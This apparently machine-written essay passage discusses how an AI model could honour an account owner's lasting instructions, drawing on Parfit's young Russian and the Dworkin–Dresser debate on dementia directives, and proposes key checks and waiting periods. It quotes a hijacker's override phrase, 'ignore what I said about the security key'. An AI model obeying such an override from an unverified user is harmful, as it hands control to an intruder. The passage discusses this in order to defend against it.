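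How to treat a lasting change of values is less clear. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as a different person.

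The young man may be right that his ideals will fade, but that doesn't mean they should govern the rest of his life. The older man may have learned something, and he is the one who will live without the estates. A similar dispute concerns medical care for people with dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes they expressed while competent should guide their treatment. Rebecca Dresser objected that people can't foresee what life with dementia will be like, and that the patient's present interests matter too.

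Parfit's example also challenges the distinction between an owner who has changed and a stranger, since the young Russian asks his wife to treat his later self almost as an intruder. But the later self still has a claim that no hijacker has, because the decision will shape his life. An AI company can't judge whether someone's character has changed so much that they count as a new person, but it can check whether they hold the right key.

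The instruction about savings avoids most of this dispute because it doesn't stop the owner from changing their values. An owner who no longer cares about saving can sign in with the key and say so. Unlike Ulysses, who had to restrain himself and whose sailors could see who was shouting at them, the account owner wants to restrain other people, whom the assistant can't see.

Some owners may also want to restrain themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the Spec's rule about sweets makes overriding too easy, and that users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making an earlier rule considerably harder to undo. This could help someone who gambles or spends compulsively, but the objections from Parfit's and Dresser's arguments apply in full here. A waiting period would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, because an owner who still wanted the change after a few days would get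 it.

Neither kind of instruction would achieve much as ordinary text. Under the Spec's rule, a hijacker could override it like any other earlier request by writing "ignore what I said about the security key". They might also be able to delete it in the settings without logging in again. The service itself would have to enforce the instruction, both in the chat and on the settings page, and require the same proof before anyone could remove it.

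It would also need proof before anyone could create the rule. Otherwise, a hijacker could enter a false preference and attach their own key to it, and the real owner couldn't correct it.

An owner who loses the key also needs a way to regain access. OpenAI's strictest login option combines recovery keys with a 48-hour lock, and a service could protect selected memories with a similar delay. The assistant could follow the owner's new preference immediately but keep the old entry until the delay ended.
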